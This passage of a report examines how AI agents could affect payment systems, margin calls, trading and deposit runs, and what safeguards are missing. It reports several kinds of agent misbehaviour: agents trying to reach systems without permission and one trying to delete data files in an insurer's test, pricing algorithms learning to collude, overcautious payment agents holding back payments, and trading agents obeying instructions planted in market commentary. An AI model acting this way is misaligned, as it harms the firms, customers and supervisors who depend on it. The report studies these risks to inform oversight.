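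That was a good answer, but part of the reasoning was wrong. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model assumed that a shortfall requires both incoming payments to fail. One failure is enough, so the chance of being short of money for the urgent payment is about 1.8%, or roughly one day in 56. Even so, setting aside another $5 would cost more than it saved on average, unless the evening loan was extremely expensive. In two of the ten runs, the model set aside more.

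Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the model became slightly less consistent as the tasks grew more complex. But each test had only ten runs, so a fall from ten matching answers to eight could be due to chance.

In a separate test, the researchers gave ChatGPT's agent mode, running on the newer GPT-5, an online multiple-choice form about cash management. The agent opened the form, answered every question and submitted it on its own. Some questions described suspicious orders, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent could process, defer, verify or flag these orders, and it tended to ask for human help.

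This is encouraging because a similar check might have caught more of the Bangladesh Bank orders. But the form listed verifying and flagging among the possible answers, a hint to be suspicious that a real payment queue does not give. The paper also does not report a false alarm rate.

In the tests, the model advised one bank on a handful of payments, with the odds supplied in the prompt. A real cash manager has to estimate those odds from the day's payment traffic. More importantly, the chance of receiving money was fixed in the tests, whereas in a payment system it depends on what other banks decide. The 99% chance in the last test would be wrong if the bank due to send the $5 used an agent that held back payments because of a 1-in-200 risk. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that their agent considers only its own costs and risks, and they call for tests with several agents and pilots at real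 banks.

### Two agents that learn from Canadian payments

An earlier study by Castro, Desai and colleagues (2021), *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used two software agents that learned by trial and error to reduce a cost. Each agent managed a simulated bank. The agents had no information about how the simulation worked, or even that it included another agent.

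The first experiment used a case small enough to solve exactly. Bank A owes nothing in the first period and 15 in the second, while bank B owes 15 and then 5. B has to set aside 20, because it receives nothing in time. A can set aside nothing and pay with the 15 it gets from B. Within 50 rounds of training, the two banks' agents came close to these amounts.

A's choice depends entirely on whether B's payment arrives. In the study, setting aside money costs 10 cents per dollar and borrowing it in the evening costs 40 cents. If B has an outage, A has to borrow 15 at a cost of 6, whereas setting it aside in the morning would have cost 1.5. But setting aside nothing is still cheaper on average unless B fails more than one day in four. An agent that minimises its own bank's costs would therefore learn not to prepare for rare outages, even if its training data included some.

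For a more realistic version, Castro and colleagues used the payments between two unnamed Canadian banks on 380 business days in 2018 and 2019, with each day divided into 12 hourly periods. The agents started by setting aside around half of their available collateral and learned to manage with less. Neither settled on a single amount, probably because each was changing the flow of money to the other as it learned.

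When delaying payments cost less than liquidity, the agent with fewer payments to make learned to set aside less and wait for the other's money, though nobody had programmed it to do so. The incentive is the same as in Bech and Garratt's game, where the bank that waits can make its own payments with money it receives from the other.

Gridlock could not occur in these runs, however, because the researchers had the agents send as much as their balances allowed in every period, let them split payments into any size, and assumed that the central bank would lend whatever was missing at the end of the day. In a separate exercise with plenty of free liquidity, the agents learned to send everything immediately. Castro and colleagues left it to later work to study agents that learn both decisions together and systems with more than two agents.

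An older simulation, *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007), included more banks, which learned from experience how much money to commit. Banks that knew about a disruption generally committed more, except when delay was very cheap or very expensive. This suggests that agents could help in an outage if someone told them promptly, although operators may need hours to diagnose the problem, as they did at T2 in 2025.

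### What if every bank had such an agent?

Suppose each of the five banks in the earlier example uses an agent as cautious as o3, and each agent treats an urgent payment as large as its bank's whole balance as possible. All five agents hold back payments, so none of the £200 million moves, even though no bank has failed and there has been no attack.

The standstill would probably end the same day, because banks have to pay before the system closes. If the agents released everything at 15:00, the £200 million of payments could settle in quick succession. But an outage at 15:00 would delay all £200 million, whereas on the normal schedule it would delay only the last £10 million. The more likely danger is that cautious agents bunch payments late in the day, when an operator has little time to recover from an outage.

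Whether this happens depends on how much money banks have. When balances are as large as they were in the euro area at the end of 2025, most banks can pay early without borrowing, so F is close to zero and they gain little by waiting. Agents could weaken that protection if they show banks how to manage with smaller balances, as the Canadian agents learned to, because the system would then move closer to the conditions in which banks gain by waiting. Davidovic and Tourpe also expect that agents optimising payment timing could change the pattern of liquidity during the day.

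Another risk is that shared models could make banks react to the same event in the same way. In an invented example, ten banks each decide every morning whether to pay early, based on how many did so the day before. With the costs in Bech's table, paying early is worthwhile for a bank only if at least 60% of the others do too. If delay cost 1 cent instead of 2, the threshold would be 80%. One morning an outage stops three banks from paying early, but it is over by the next day.

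| Banks paying early | All need 60% | All need 80% | Each needs a different share, from 0% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 day later | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 days later | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 days later | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the example, identical banks either ignore the outage or all stop paying early, and nothing then makes them start again. Banks with different thresholds lose some early payments but recover within three days. If the outage had hit five banks, the group that needed 60% would also have stopped, while the mixed group would have recovered in five days.

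Real banks would not stay stuck for long, since central banks can see the delays and call the treasurers. Banks also face different costs, so even those using the same model would not all have the same threshold. But a model that is itself strongly cautious could narrow these differences. In the o3 tests, the model showed the same caution whatever the amounts and wording. Aldasoro and Desai list synchronised behaviour among the risks of relying on similar systems.

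### Could shared models help banks coordinate?

This similarity could also make early payment easier. If two banks know that their agents run the same model and have the same information, each can expect the other to make the same choice. That rules out the cases in Bech's table where one bank pays early and the other waits. Either both pay early, at no cost, or both wait, at a cost of 2 cents each. An agent that reasoned this way would pay early.

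Recent work on language models in abstract games points in this direction. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents with the option to cooperate took other agents' payoffs into account. They moved towards the best outcome for the group when they were all in the same position, but reached a different, less favourable outcome when their positions differed greatly. The second result may be the relevant one for banks, which are very unequal in size.

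Communication could help too. Bech mentions that costless messages before a game made coordination easier in some experiments with people. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit when language models play a repeated game with a counterpart. Agents at two banks could tell each other at 08:00 that they intended to pay by 10:00. Neither would gain by breaking its promise in the version of the game with a fee, but in the version with pledged securities, each would save 3 cents by letting the other pay first.

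That temptation also affects which model a bank would choose. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses games in which each language model guides a share of the players. The model with the larger share does worse in a prisoner's dilemma, because the other model exploits its willingness to cooperate, but better in a game that rewards players for being in the majority. A bank in a system with pledged securities might therefore prefer an uncommon agent that waits while other banks' agents pay early. If enough banks did that, cooperation would break down.

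Agents could in principle learn to cooperate from experience alone, but real trading days would provide that experience too slowly. Castro and colleagues mention a study in which two pricing algorithms took an average of 500,000 rounds to learn to keep prices high together. At one round per business day, that would take about 2,000 years. Banks would have to train such agents in simulations, and the agents' performance would be limited by how accurately the simulations modelled the behaviour of other banks.

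Direct evidence from payment systems is only beginning to appear. *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues), a 2026 conference paper, examines how agents affect each other. Other experiments with groups of language models have concentrated on depositors and lenders, as in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026).

### Rules that already discourage waiting

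Central banks faced the problem of delayed payments long before AI. Their remedies change the costs banks face, so they can work on software as well as on people. Bech describes several that were in use in 2008. Banks in the UK's large-value system had to send on average half of their payments by value before noon and three-quarters by 14:30. The Swiss system charged more for payments later in the day, which raises the cost of delay (D). Many central banks accepted a wide range of securities as collateral, which lowers the cost of collateral (C).

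Some systems can also match payments that offset each other, so neither bank needs to pledge securities for them. In the example with pledged securities, this cuts each bank's cost from 5 cents to nothing when both pay early. Waiting is then the better choice only if the other bank also waits. Both banks may still wait if each expects the other to, but Bech thinks they would both pay early because that is cheaper.

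AI agents could follow payment deadlines more exactly than central banks intended. A cash manager who has to send half the day's payments by noon may send them throughout the morning, partly out of habit. An agent that minimises cost would wait until just before noon. If every bank's agent did this, half the day's payments would arrive within a few minutes. A central bank could set more deadlines or raise its charges gradually through the day, as the Swiss did, so that no single moment was the cheapest time to pay.

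The costs are harder to get right because neither researchers nor central banks can observe what a delay costs a bank, which depends on private contracts and customers' patience. A human manager can estimate the cost by judgement. A bank that trains an agent by trial and error has to write down a number, while a bank that asks a language model relies on whatever number the model's answers imply. The o3 answers implied that a dollar of urgent payments mattered at least 40 times as much as a dollar of ordinary ones, and a bank would discover such an assumption only by testing for it.

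## Can trading and deposit agents overload clearing and settlement?

Banks plan their cash around payments that mostly arrive on schedule. Falling markets and deposit withdrawals can require large extra payments at a few hours' notice. AI agents could make both worse by selling at the same moment or by moving savings out of a bank all at once. Payment systems can usually process the extra payments, but the firms that owe them may not have the cash by the deadline.

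### One margin call

Clearinghouses collect two kinds of margin. Members whose positions lost value that day pay variation margin, which the clearinghouse passes to the members on the other side. Initial margin is a deposit against future losses that the clearinghouse keeps while the position is open. Clearinghouses usually raise initial margin when prices swing more, so a volatile day tends to increase both.

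In a hypothetical example, a trading firm holds £1 billion of government bond futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the price of the bonds. It has deposited £25 million, or 2.5%, as initial margin. One morning the price falls 4%, and the firm owes £40 million in variation margin. The clearinghouse also raises its initial margin rate to 5%. The position is now worth £960 million, so the firm must have £48 million on deposit, £23 million more than it has. At 10:00 the clearinghouse calls for the total of £63 million by noon, but the firm has only £15 million available.

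| How the firm could cover the other £48 million | Cash by noon? | Who is affected next |
|---|---|---|
| Draw on a credit line | Yes | Its bank, which has to send out £48 million at short notice |
| Sell bonds | Probably not, because bond sales usually settle the next working day | Other bondholders, if the price falls |
| Close the futures position | No extra cash needed, if the clearinghouse recalculates in time | Other holders of the futures, who face £960 million of selling |

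Closing the position works because the firm gets its £25 million deposit back, which together with the spare £15 million pays for the loss. But the firm has to sell £960 million of futures to cover a £48 million shortfall, so a modest cash shortage can lead to very large sales.

Of the £63 million, £40 million goes to firms that gained from the price fall. The clearinghouse holds the other £23 million, so market participants have that much less cash to pay each other with, unless the firm is allowed to pledge securities instead.

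Sales forced by one margin call can cause the next. Suppose ten such firms close their positions, selling £9.6 billion of futures. Assume that each £1 billion sold within an hour lowers the price by 0.25% and that buyers return by the next hour. If the firms spread their sales over twelve trading hours, the price dips by 0.2%, and other firms that hold £50 billion of the same futures owe £100 million in variation margin. If the ten firms' agents sell the same £9.6 billion within one hour, the price drops by 2.4% and the other holders owe £1.2 billion.

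Short deadlines also leave little time to recover from technical failures. If a payment system fails at 10:00 and takes its full two-hour target to restart, the outage has used up all the time the firm had to pay.

### Margin calls in real markets

The largest recent surge in margin calls came at the start of the pandemic. Clearinghouses' calls for variation margin peaked at $140 billion on 9 March 2020, and initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion over the month, according to Finadium's *BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO finalise analysis of margining practices during the March 2020 market turmoil*. The increases varied widely by asset type (Investment Executive's *Global regs seek safer margin calls*).

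The peak margin call was less than 5% of what Fedwire alone carried on an average day a year later, so payment systems could handle the volume. But banks already had little room for error when the calls came. In simulations by Eisenbach and colleagues, the loss of a top-five American bank would have done the most damage in early March 2020.

People and conventional trading programs, not language models, caused this surge, and they can still produce smaller ones. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described hedge funds that trade government bonds with borrowed money and follow similar strategies in several countries. Market contacts indicated that sales by such funds had contributed to a rise in French bond yields. The effects on other markets were limited, and UK government bonds traded normally. Correlated behaviour therefore already exists without AI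 agents, and the important question is how much they would add to it.

So far, few firms let agents act freely. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 80% of the financial firms that answered the full survey used agents to support human decisions, 46% let them act within set limits, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of financial work. In trading, as of June, firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability (*Agents of change*, 2026).

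In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) goes further, describing the risks as likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". In November, the committee judged that agents could amplify market swings even if each one worked as intended, though it considered their use in the most important financial functions still limited.

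The Bank of England rejects a parliamentary committee's charge that it has taken a "wait-and-see" approach, and told MPs that it was running simulations focused on herding (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). In one of its projects, with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, language models manage portfolios in a simulated market (BIS's *Project Logos* (2026)). The project was still running as of its last update in June.

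Economists have long had ways to measure herding among investors, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that applies them to agents trading in live markets. The evidence on how agents might behave therefore comes from experiments and simulations.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding, in economists' narrow sense, means ignoring your own information to copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested four language models for herding by giving them a task from a 2009 experiment, in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each participant got a private clue about whether the asset was worth a lot or a little, and could also see earlier trades.

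The models acted on their private clues in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In about 20% of cases, the professionals ignored their clue because of what others had done. The models did this in 0% to 9% of cases, and when they did, they usually traded against the trend. If investors in real markets behaved like the models, fewer price bubbles would form.

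In the trading experiments reported in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most models kept prices near the asset's underlying value, whereas human groups typically produce bubbles and crashes. The models' final portfolios were also more alike than people's.

The first experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to real trading. The models relied so heavily on their own clues that they sometimes missed profits, because other people's trades also contain information. Also, trading firms would presumably tell their models how to maximise profit, and when Hansen and Lee did this, the models followed others when doing so was profitable, though not readily.

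The second weakness is that every participant had its own clue. If a hundred banks use the same model to read the same news, their agents can all make the same trades even if each relies only on its own judgement. The models also shared at least one quirk. They made very few rational decisions when a red signal meant that the asset was probably valuable and a green one that it probably was not, apparently because they had learned the usual meaning of the colours.

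### When agents make the same mistake

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separated the part of each model's trading that responds to the gap between price and true value from everything else. They then measured how similar the leftover part was across models. The result matters because independent mistakes cancel out in a large group and shared ones do not. If each of N agents' leftover trading has variance σ², and any two agents' leftovers have correlation ρ, then the group average has this variance:

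(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows, but the second does not. In tests of seven models on 64 trading situations, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. With a hundred agents, the typical size of the average error is therefore about seven times what it would be if their mistakes were independent.

The similarity was greater among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Using several suppliers may therefore protect firms less than it appears to. However, the link with capability rests on only seven models. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical test overstates the strength of the evidence.

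The researchers also simulated a market for one asset, mixing language models with traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share grew. They then gave every agent, in every round, eight pieces of commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders, and many agents sold even when the asset was cheap.

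The commentary also included an instruction to use the lower value, so the test partly measured how readily the agents followed instructions. Real news reports rarely agree so completely, and professional traders would be tougher competition than ones who trade at random. Still, the experiment shows that the same agents can calm a market or disrupt it, depending on what they all read.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result mathematically. In their analysis, adding more agents does not dilute the risk from a shared AI model, so they argue for limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Lee also co-wrote the herding experiments that found models steadier than people. The findings are compatible because the experiments concern agents copying one another, while the monograph concerns errors that come from a shared model. The monograph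 uses illustrative numbers, so it does not estimate the current size of the risk.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Trading algorithms could also coordinate without being told to. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms that set prices for competing sellers reliably learned to keep them high without communicating. In later simulations by Dou and colleagues, trading algorithms similarly earned more than competition should allow. Another team found that language models setting prices also learned to collude.

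An algorithm that acted every second would complete the 500,000 rounds of learning in under six days, but the same rounds would take millennia at the pace of a bank's daily payments.

Collusion would make margin calls worse, without necessarily causing them, if agents that normally buy when others have to sell learned that they all earn more by waiting for lower prices. In the margin example, £1 billion of forced sales would then push the price down by more than 0.25%. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Nobody has published evidence of language models colluding in a live financial market.

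### Agents that can withdraw their money

Investors can also cause a rush for cash by asking for their money back. To study this, Anand and colleagues simulated an investment fund in which early withdrawals hurt the investors who stay. They compared language models with simple algorithms that learn by trial and error, which are already common in trading.

The trial-and-error algorithms withdrew too often when the fund could default, even if staying was better on average. This is called the "hot stove effect". An algorithm that loses money by staying invested becomes less likely to stay invested again, so it never gets enough good outcomes to correct its estimate. The language models were largely unaffected because they calculated the expected return instead of learning from losses.

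The models were less dependable when the right choice depended on what others would do. If a fund is neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, it makes sense for an investor to do what the others do. In these cases, even when a model had the same instructions, its predictions varied from one run to the next, and some investors left while others stayed. Giving each investor a slightly different private signal about the fund made their decisions more consistent.

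*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, from September 2026, uses a simulation framework called FRAIL to study financial decisions by AI agents over repeated rounds. In one setting, 15 depositors at a bank decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. Those who stay to the end get 1.114 units for every unit deposited if the bank survives, while those who withdraw get back exactly what they deposited. The bank has little cash, so it has to sell long-term assets at a discount to pay them. In a second setting, eight lenders decide whether to renew loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. The researchers tested seven models, five times each, and in every run all the depositors or lenders were copies of the same model.

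Nobody told the agents to cause trouble. The bank still failed in 77% of runs and the borrower in 83%.

| Model | Bank survived | Bank survived, with depositor coalitions | Borrower survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
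| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 8 of 35 | 26 of 35 | 6 of 35 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Copies of DeepSeek never caused the bank to fail but caused the borrower to fail every time. The study did not test mixed groups, which a real bank would have.

The researchers chose settings in which the bank would survive if depositors cooperated but could fail if they did not. On the stated figures, the bank can pay out about 8.5 of its 15 units and remain solvent, so roughly nine depositors must withdraw for it to fail. The borrower is more fragile because, under its rules, it becomes slightly insolvent if both lenders due in the first round ask for repayment.

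The simulation also made runs more likely by asking each agent for a percentage chance of withdrawing and then drawing the outcome at random. An agent that answered 10% in every round would have a 72% chance of leaving at some point. If all fifteen did so, about eleven would be gone by the end and the bank would fail, even though each preferred to stay in every round. The researchers leave a version with yes-or-no choices to later work. The prompt also reminded agents that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of risk.

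These choices do not explain everything. Without coalitions, the agents' stated chance of withdrawing rose towards 53% as the runs went on, well beyond mild caution. In a retest of four of the models, the bank had more cash and better returns but survived only 3 of 20 runs. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would have done better. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day.

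Depositor coalitions cut the bank's failure rate from 77% to 26%. Members had to give notice before withdrawing, could see how much money the group had committed, and could vote to show the total to outsiders. Paying depositors to stay worked less well, with a failure rate of 46%, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. The best results came when many agents committed in the first few rounds.

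All nine remaining failures came from the two GPT models. A real coalition would also need depositors to give up instant access to their money and someone to enforce that promise as strictly as the simulation did.

### Automatic sweeping of deposits

Agents could also move deposits when nobody is worried about a bank. A sweeping agent checks interest rates and transfers its owner's savings to whichever account pays most. Savers gain from this, and banks have to compete harder for deposits. But many banks rely on customers rarely switching.

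In an invented example, Bank X has £10 billion in instant-access savings and £1.5 billion at the central bank. A rival starts paying half a percentage point more interest. Normally this would draw away 1% of the savings in a week, or £20 million each working day. But if agents manage a fifth of the savings and all of them check rates at 08:00, they could order £2 billion of transfers over the next two hours, more than Bank X has at the central bank.

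Bank X's customers would notice a problem long before the bank ran out of money, because Faster Payments caps what a bank can owe at the cash it has set aside. If Bank X has set aside £300 million, the sweeping reaches that cap in 18 minutes. Its other customers' rent and bill payments then get stuck too, until the bank sets aside more money or the banks settle what they owe.

Any money Bank X pays out goes to the rival's account at the central bank, so the system as a whole loses nothing. Bank X can borrow the money back or borrow from the central bank against bonds. Other banks should be willing to lend because Bank X is sound. But at 08:18 they may not be able to tell whether a rate change or a bank run is causing the outflow, and may hold on to their cash, as in the timing game between banks.

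Bank X could stop the outflow by matching the rival's rate, which would cost it £50 million a year in extra interest on savings. It could also slow withdrawals by agents. Business Quarter reports that some financial firms already restrict outside software's access to customers' accounts.

The Financial Policy Committee warned in November that widespread use of agents could in future speed up the movement of deposits and leave banks and regulators less time to respond. Alarmed customers withdrew money from Silicon Valley Bank quickly even without agents. Agents that sweep deposits into higher-paying accounts could cause smaller, similarly fast outflows whenever a competitor raises its rate.

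Sweeping agents that look only at interest rates can also move money into a weak bank, since a bank that is short of cash may offer high rates to attract deposits. Those deposits would help keep the bank going. But if the agents' owners had also told them to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, all that money could leave on the same morning.

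## Which safeguards are missing?

In 2026, supervisors gave banks much guidance on controlling their own AI agents but did much less about failures that spread from one firm to another. Most of the missing safeguards concern these spreading failures. The table ranks seven gaps by how strong the evidence is that they matter, giving real events more weight than simulations, and simulations more weight than invented examples.

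| Rank | Missing safeguard | Best evidence that it matters | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A way to pay when digital payments fail | Real outages left shops taking only cash | Somebody must cover purchases that buyers cannot afford |
| 2 | Oversight of AI developers as shared suppliers | Real failures at cloud and software suppliers | Banks may check their suppliers less carefully |
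| 3 | Binding rules on human approval | Checks stopped most of the Bangladesh Bank theft | Delay |
| 4 | Stress tests in which many firms fail together | Simulations and one real supplier attack | Firms must share secrets |
| 5 | Incident reports that record an agent's role | Forms lack the field, but the harm is unknown | Unreliable answers |
| 6 | A marker for agent payments | Experiments, and payment counts that nobody can interpret | Agents can hide |
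| 7 | Limits and stop switches across firms | Mostly invented examples | A halt can trap money |

### New guidance for individual firms

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its sound practices for adopting AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all 12. Four cover how a firm governs AI as a whole, including who is accountable for it. The other eight apply to individual systems and include initial risk assessment, monitoring, human oversight, cybersecurity and dependence on outside suppliers. The practices are not binding, and firms can adapt them to their size. The FSB (2026) described them as a "menu" in its summary of the June draft.

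The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The comparison with employees was risky because a clerk told to cut costs knows not to cancel the fire insurance, while an agent may not. In one FSB case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

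GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, argued in July that the practices in the FSB's guidance should stay voluntary and not become prescriptive rules. Orrick (2026) reports that the FSB did not design the June draft for the risks of frontier AI models, although some of the practices would help with them.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners that covers payments. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the software is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos.

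That is sensible advice for one bank, but the OCC does not require banks to add up their AI risks, so it will have no totals to compare between banks. If forty banks each control a similar agent well, an examiner visiting them one at a time could approve all forty without noticing that the agents all use the same model.

### A way to pay when digital payments fail

On 1 December 2026, the think tank OMFIF and Giesecke+Devrient, a German company that makes banknotes and digital currency technology, published a survey of 25 central banks. Tronco reports that more than 70% called a 24-hour outage at their country's largest payment provider a critical or significant threat to financial stability. Yet 92% said people could not pay offline, or could do so only in limited or proprietary ways.

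Concentration is one concern. In 57% of the markets surveyed, the three largest providers handle three-quarters of transactions, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Digitales Zentralbankgeld* (2026). If one of them fails, the others may not have the capacity to take over. Seventy-one percent of the central banks want the public sector to intervene in offline payments.

These are opinions from a small sample, and Giesecke+Devrient would profit from one of the remedies, digital central bank money. Actual outages are better evidence. After the ransomware attack on BridgePay in February, some American merchants and local governments could take only cash.

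Many shops already have the equipment to take card payments offline. Normally the terminal asks the customer's bank to approve each purchase. Without a connection, the terminal can check the card's chip itself, store the purchase and send it to the bank later, but the bank cannot check the balance in the meantime. Suppose a customer with €80 in her account buys groceries for €60, fuel for €50 and medicine for €40 during an outage. When the terminals reconnect, she owes €150, and either her bank or the shops must cover the missing €70 until she pays.

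Tronco calls services of this kind hybrids, because they need a connection later to finish the payment. In 2024, Federal Reserve staff found no evidence of a fully offline digital system in use anywhere. Such a system would store the money on the customer's card or phone. The device would deduct €60 for the groceries and then decline the fuel payment, so no one would have to cover a shortfall.

That protection depends on the secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stops the owner from spending the same money twice. Golemanov (2026), in *The offline digital euro*, asks what protection remains if the chip fails. Someone who broke it could spend the €80 repeatedly, and no bank would see the purchases as they happened. The issuer could limit the loss by capping how much each device holds, but a low cap would also limit what honest people can buy in a long outage.

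The Baltic countries have chosen the cheaper hybrid. Their central banks are preparing for power and telecoms failures, including those caused by attacks on infrastructure (Thiffault, 2026, *Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says*). In Estonia, where cards account for about 70% of purchases in shops, the central bank classifies card payments as an essential service and limits offline payments to necessities such as food, fuel and medicine. A manager at the bank SEB said little would change for banks because card terminals could already accept offline payments, according to ERR News' *Card payments soon possible without internet access*.

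Estonia tested the arrangement in June 2026 with its largest grocery chains, including Selver, Maxima and Lidl. Offline card payments generally worked, and only a few customers could not pay during the hour-long exercise, mostly young people who had brought a phone but no card or cash (bb.lv's *Paying with cards without internet* (2026)). The 24 hours in the central bank survey would be much harder than one hour in shops that knew about the exercise, because some customers' accounts would run out of money and unpaid purchases would accumulate.

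Latvia's scheme covers ten retailers, including four fuel retailers and three pharmacy chains, and accepts cards from four banks. Latvijas Banka, the country's central bank, says the scheme has already kept shops open during real connection failures. Latvia also has a network of critical cash machines that it will refill first in a crisis.

All of these plans still include cash. The National Audit Office of Estonia concluded that cash remains essential in a crisis, after finding that offline card payments were not fully developed at the time of its audit. An Estonian regulation published in the official gazette, Riigi Teataja, requires banks to let customers withdraw money from other banks' machines and to be able to accept payment orders through at least one alternative channel. Relying on cash is harder in Finland, where only one in ten people mainly uses it. Finland plans a domestic instant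 payment network and reserve accounts that households could draw on, according to TechRound.

None of this would replace a failed real-time gross settlement system. Offline cards let people buy food, but they do not deliver wages or let a bank meet a margin call. Card terminals also need electricity, which many lacked during the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

### Oversight of AI and cloud suppliers

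In 2025, firms traced 29% of major incidents in the EU to third parties. The FSB has identified reliance on a small number of suppliers as a key vulnerability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). One of the FSB's 12 practices is for each firm to manage that dependence. A bank can do this only partly, because it cannot see who else uses the same supplier or the same backup.

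The EU lets its three supervisory authorities oversee critical third-party suppliers directly. They can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that does not cooperate, but they cannot force it to follow the recommendations. As a last resort, a bank's supervisor can order the bank to stop using the supplier, but this would be hard with a large cloud company because the bank's services depend on it.

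The authorities' first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but the list included no company that mainly develops them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. It had named none by January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, when a parliamentary committee urged it to designate AI and cloud providers.

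Overseeing cloud companies covers the servers on which AI models run, but not what the models do. Suppose a developer updates a model overnight, and the next morning the treasury agents at thirty banks all hold back payments that they would have sent the day before. The cloud company has nothing to report, because its servers are working normally. There is still a reasonable argument for starting with cloud companies, because banks often use AI models through them.

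A developer can also withdraw a model. When Anthropic suspended its latest models in 2026, customers lost access without any technical failure. This was an inconvenience for most banks, because few yet depend on a particular model for critical work. A bank whose agents ran its payment queue would need a replacement that same day, but testing one thoroughly could take weeks.

Designation has drawbacks besides the fees that suppliers pay for their oversight. Banks may take it as a seal of approval and check the supplier less carefully. It also adds little if the developer is abroad and can decline to serve European banks. A rule that required every bank to keep a second supplier ready could move the problem to the backup. If fifty banks all named the same one, they would overload it when the main supplier failed, as happened in Google's London outage.

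### Human approval

The Bangladesh Bank theft is the strongest real-world evidence for checking payments before they settle, because checks, helped by luck, saved most of the money. In tests, sellers manipulated shopping agents, which suggests that agents will also need checks.

The FSB now tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, but leaves the choice of triggers to each firm. Davidovic and Tourpe would add a manual override and dashboards that let supervisors follow agents' decisions. They also point to Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which asks organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve.

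The insurer's test shows that a trigger based on amount alone isn't enough. Deleting a file moves no money, and neither does changing the account number on a supplier's record, though that change can send a later, ordinary-looking payment to a thief. A useful list of triggers would therefore also include changes to payment details, first payments to a new recipient and any attempt to use a system for the first time.

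Banks can easily underestimate how many people they need to approve payments, because approvals bunch together on bad days. Suppose a bank's agent prepares 2,000 payments a day and 80 of them need approval. At five minutes each, one person can check them in under seven hours. On a volatile day, 300 payments need approval, and half of them arrive in the same two hours. Checking those 150 takes more than twelve hours of work, so the bank needs seven people at once. If it has two, they will either approve payments almost unread or leave most of them waiting.

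Waiting for approval can also leave other banks short of money. If each of three banks needs the previous bank's money before it can pay, and each starts a 30-minute check only when the money arrives, the last payment goes out 90 minutes late. That delay is enough to make a solvent firm miss a margin call due at noon. Banks can avoid most of the delay by approving payments in the morning and releasing them when the money comes in, though the approver will not know what happens between approval and release.

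Davidovic and Tourpe accept that human approval is not enough on its own when many failures happen at once or time is short. It is also impractical for small retail payments. Nobody can read hundreds of payment attempts a second, so fixed limits in ordinary software have to check them instead.

### Stress tests in which many firms fail together

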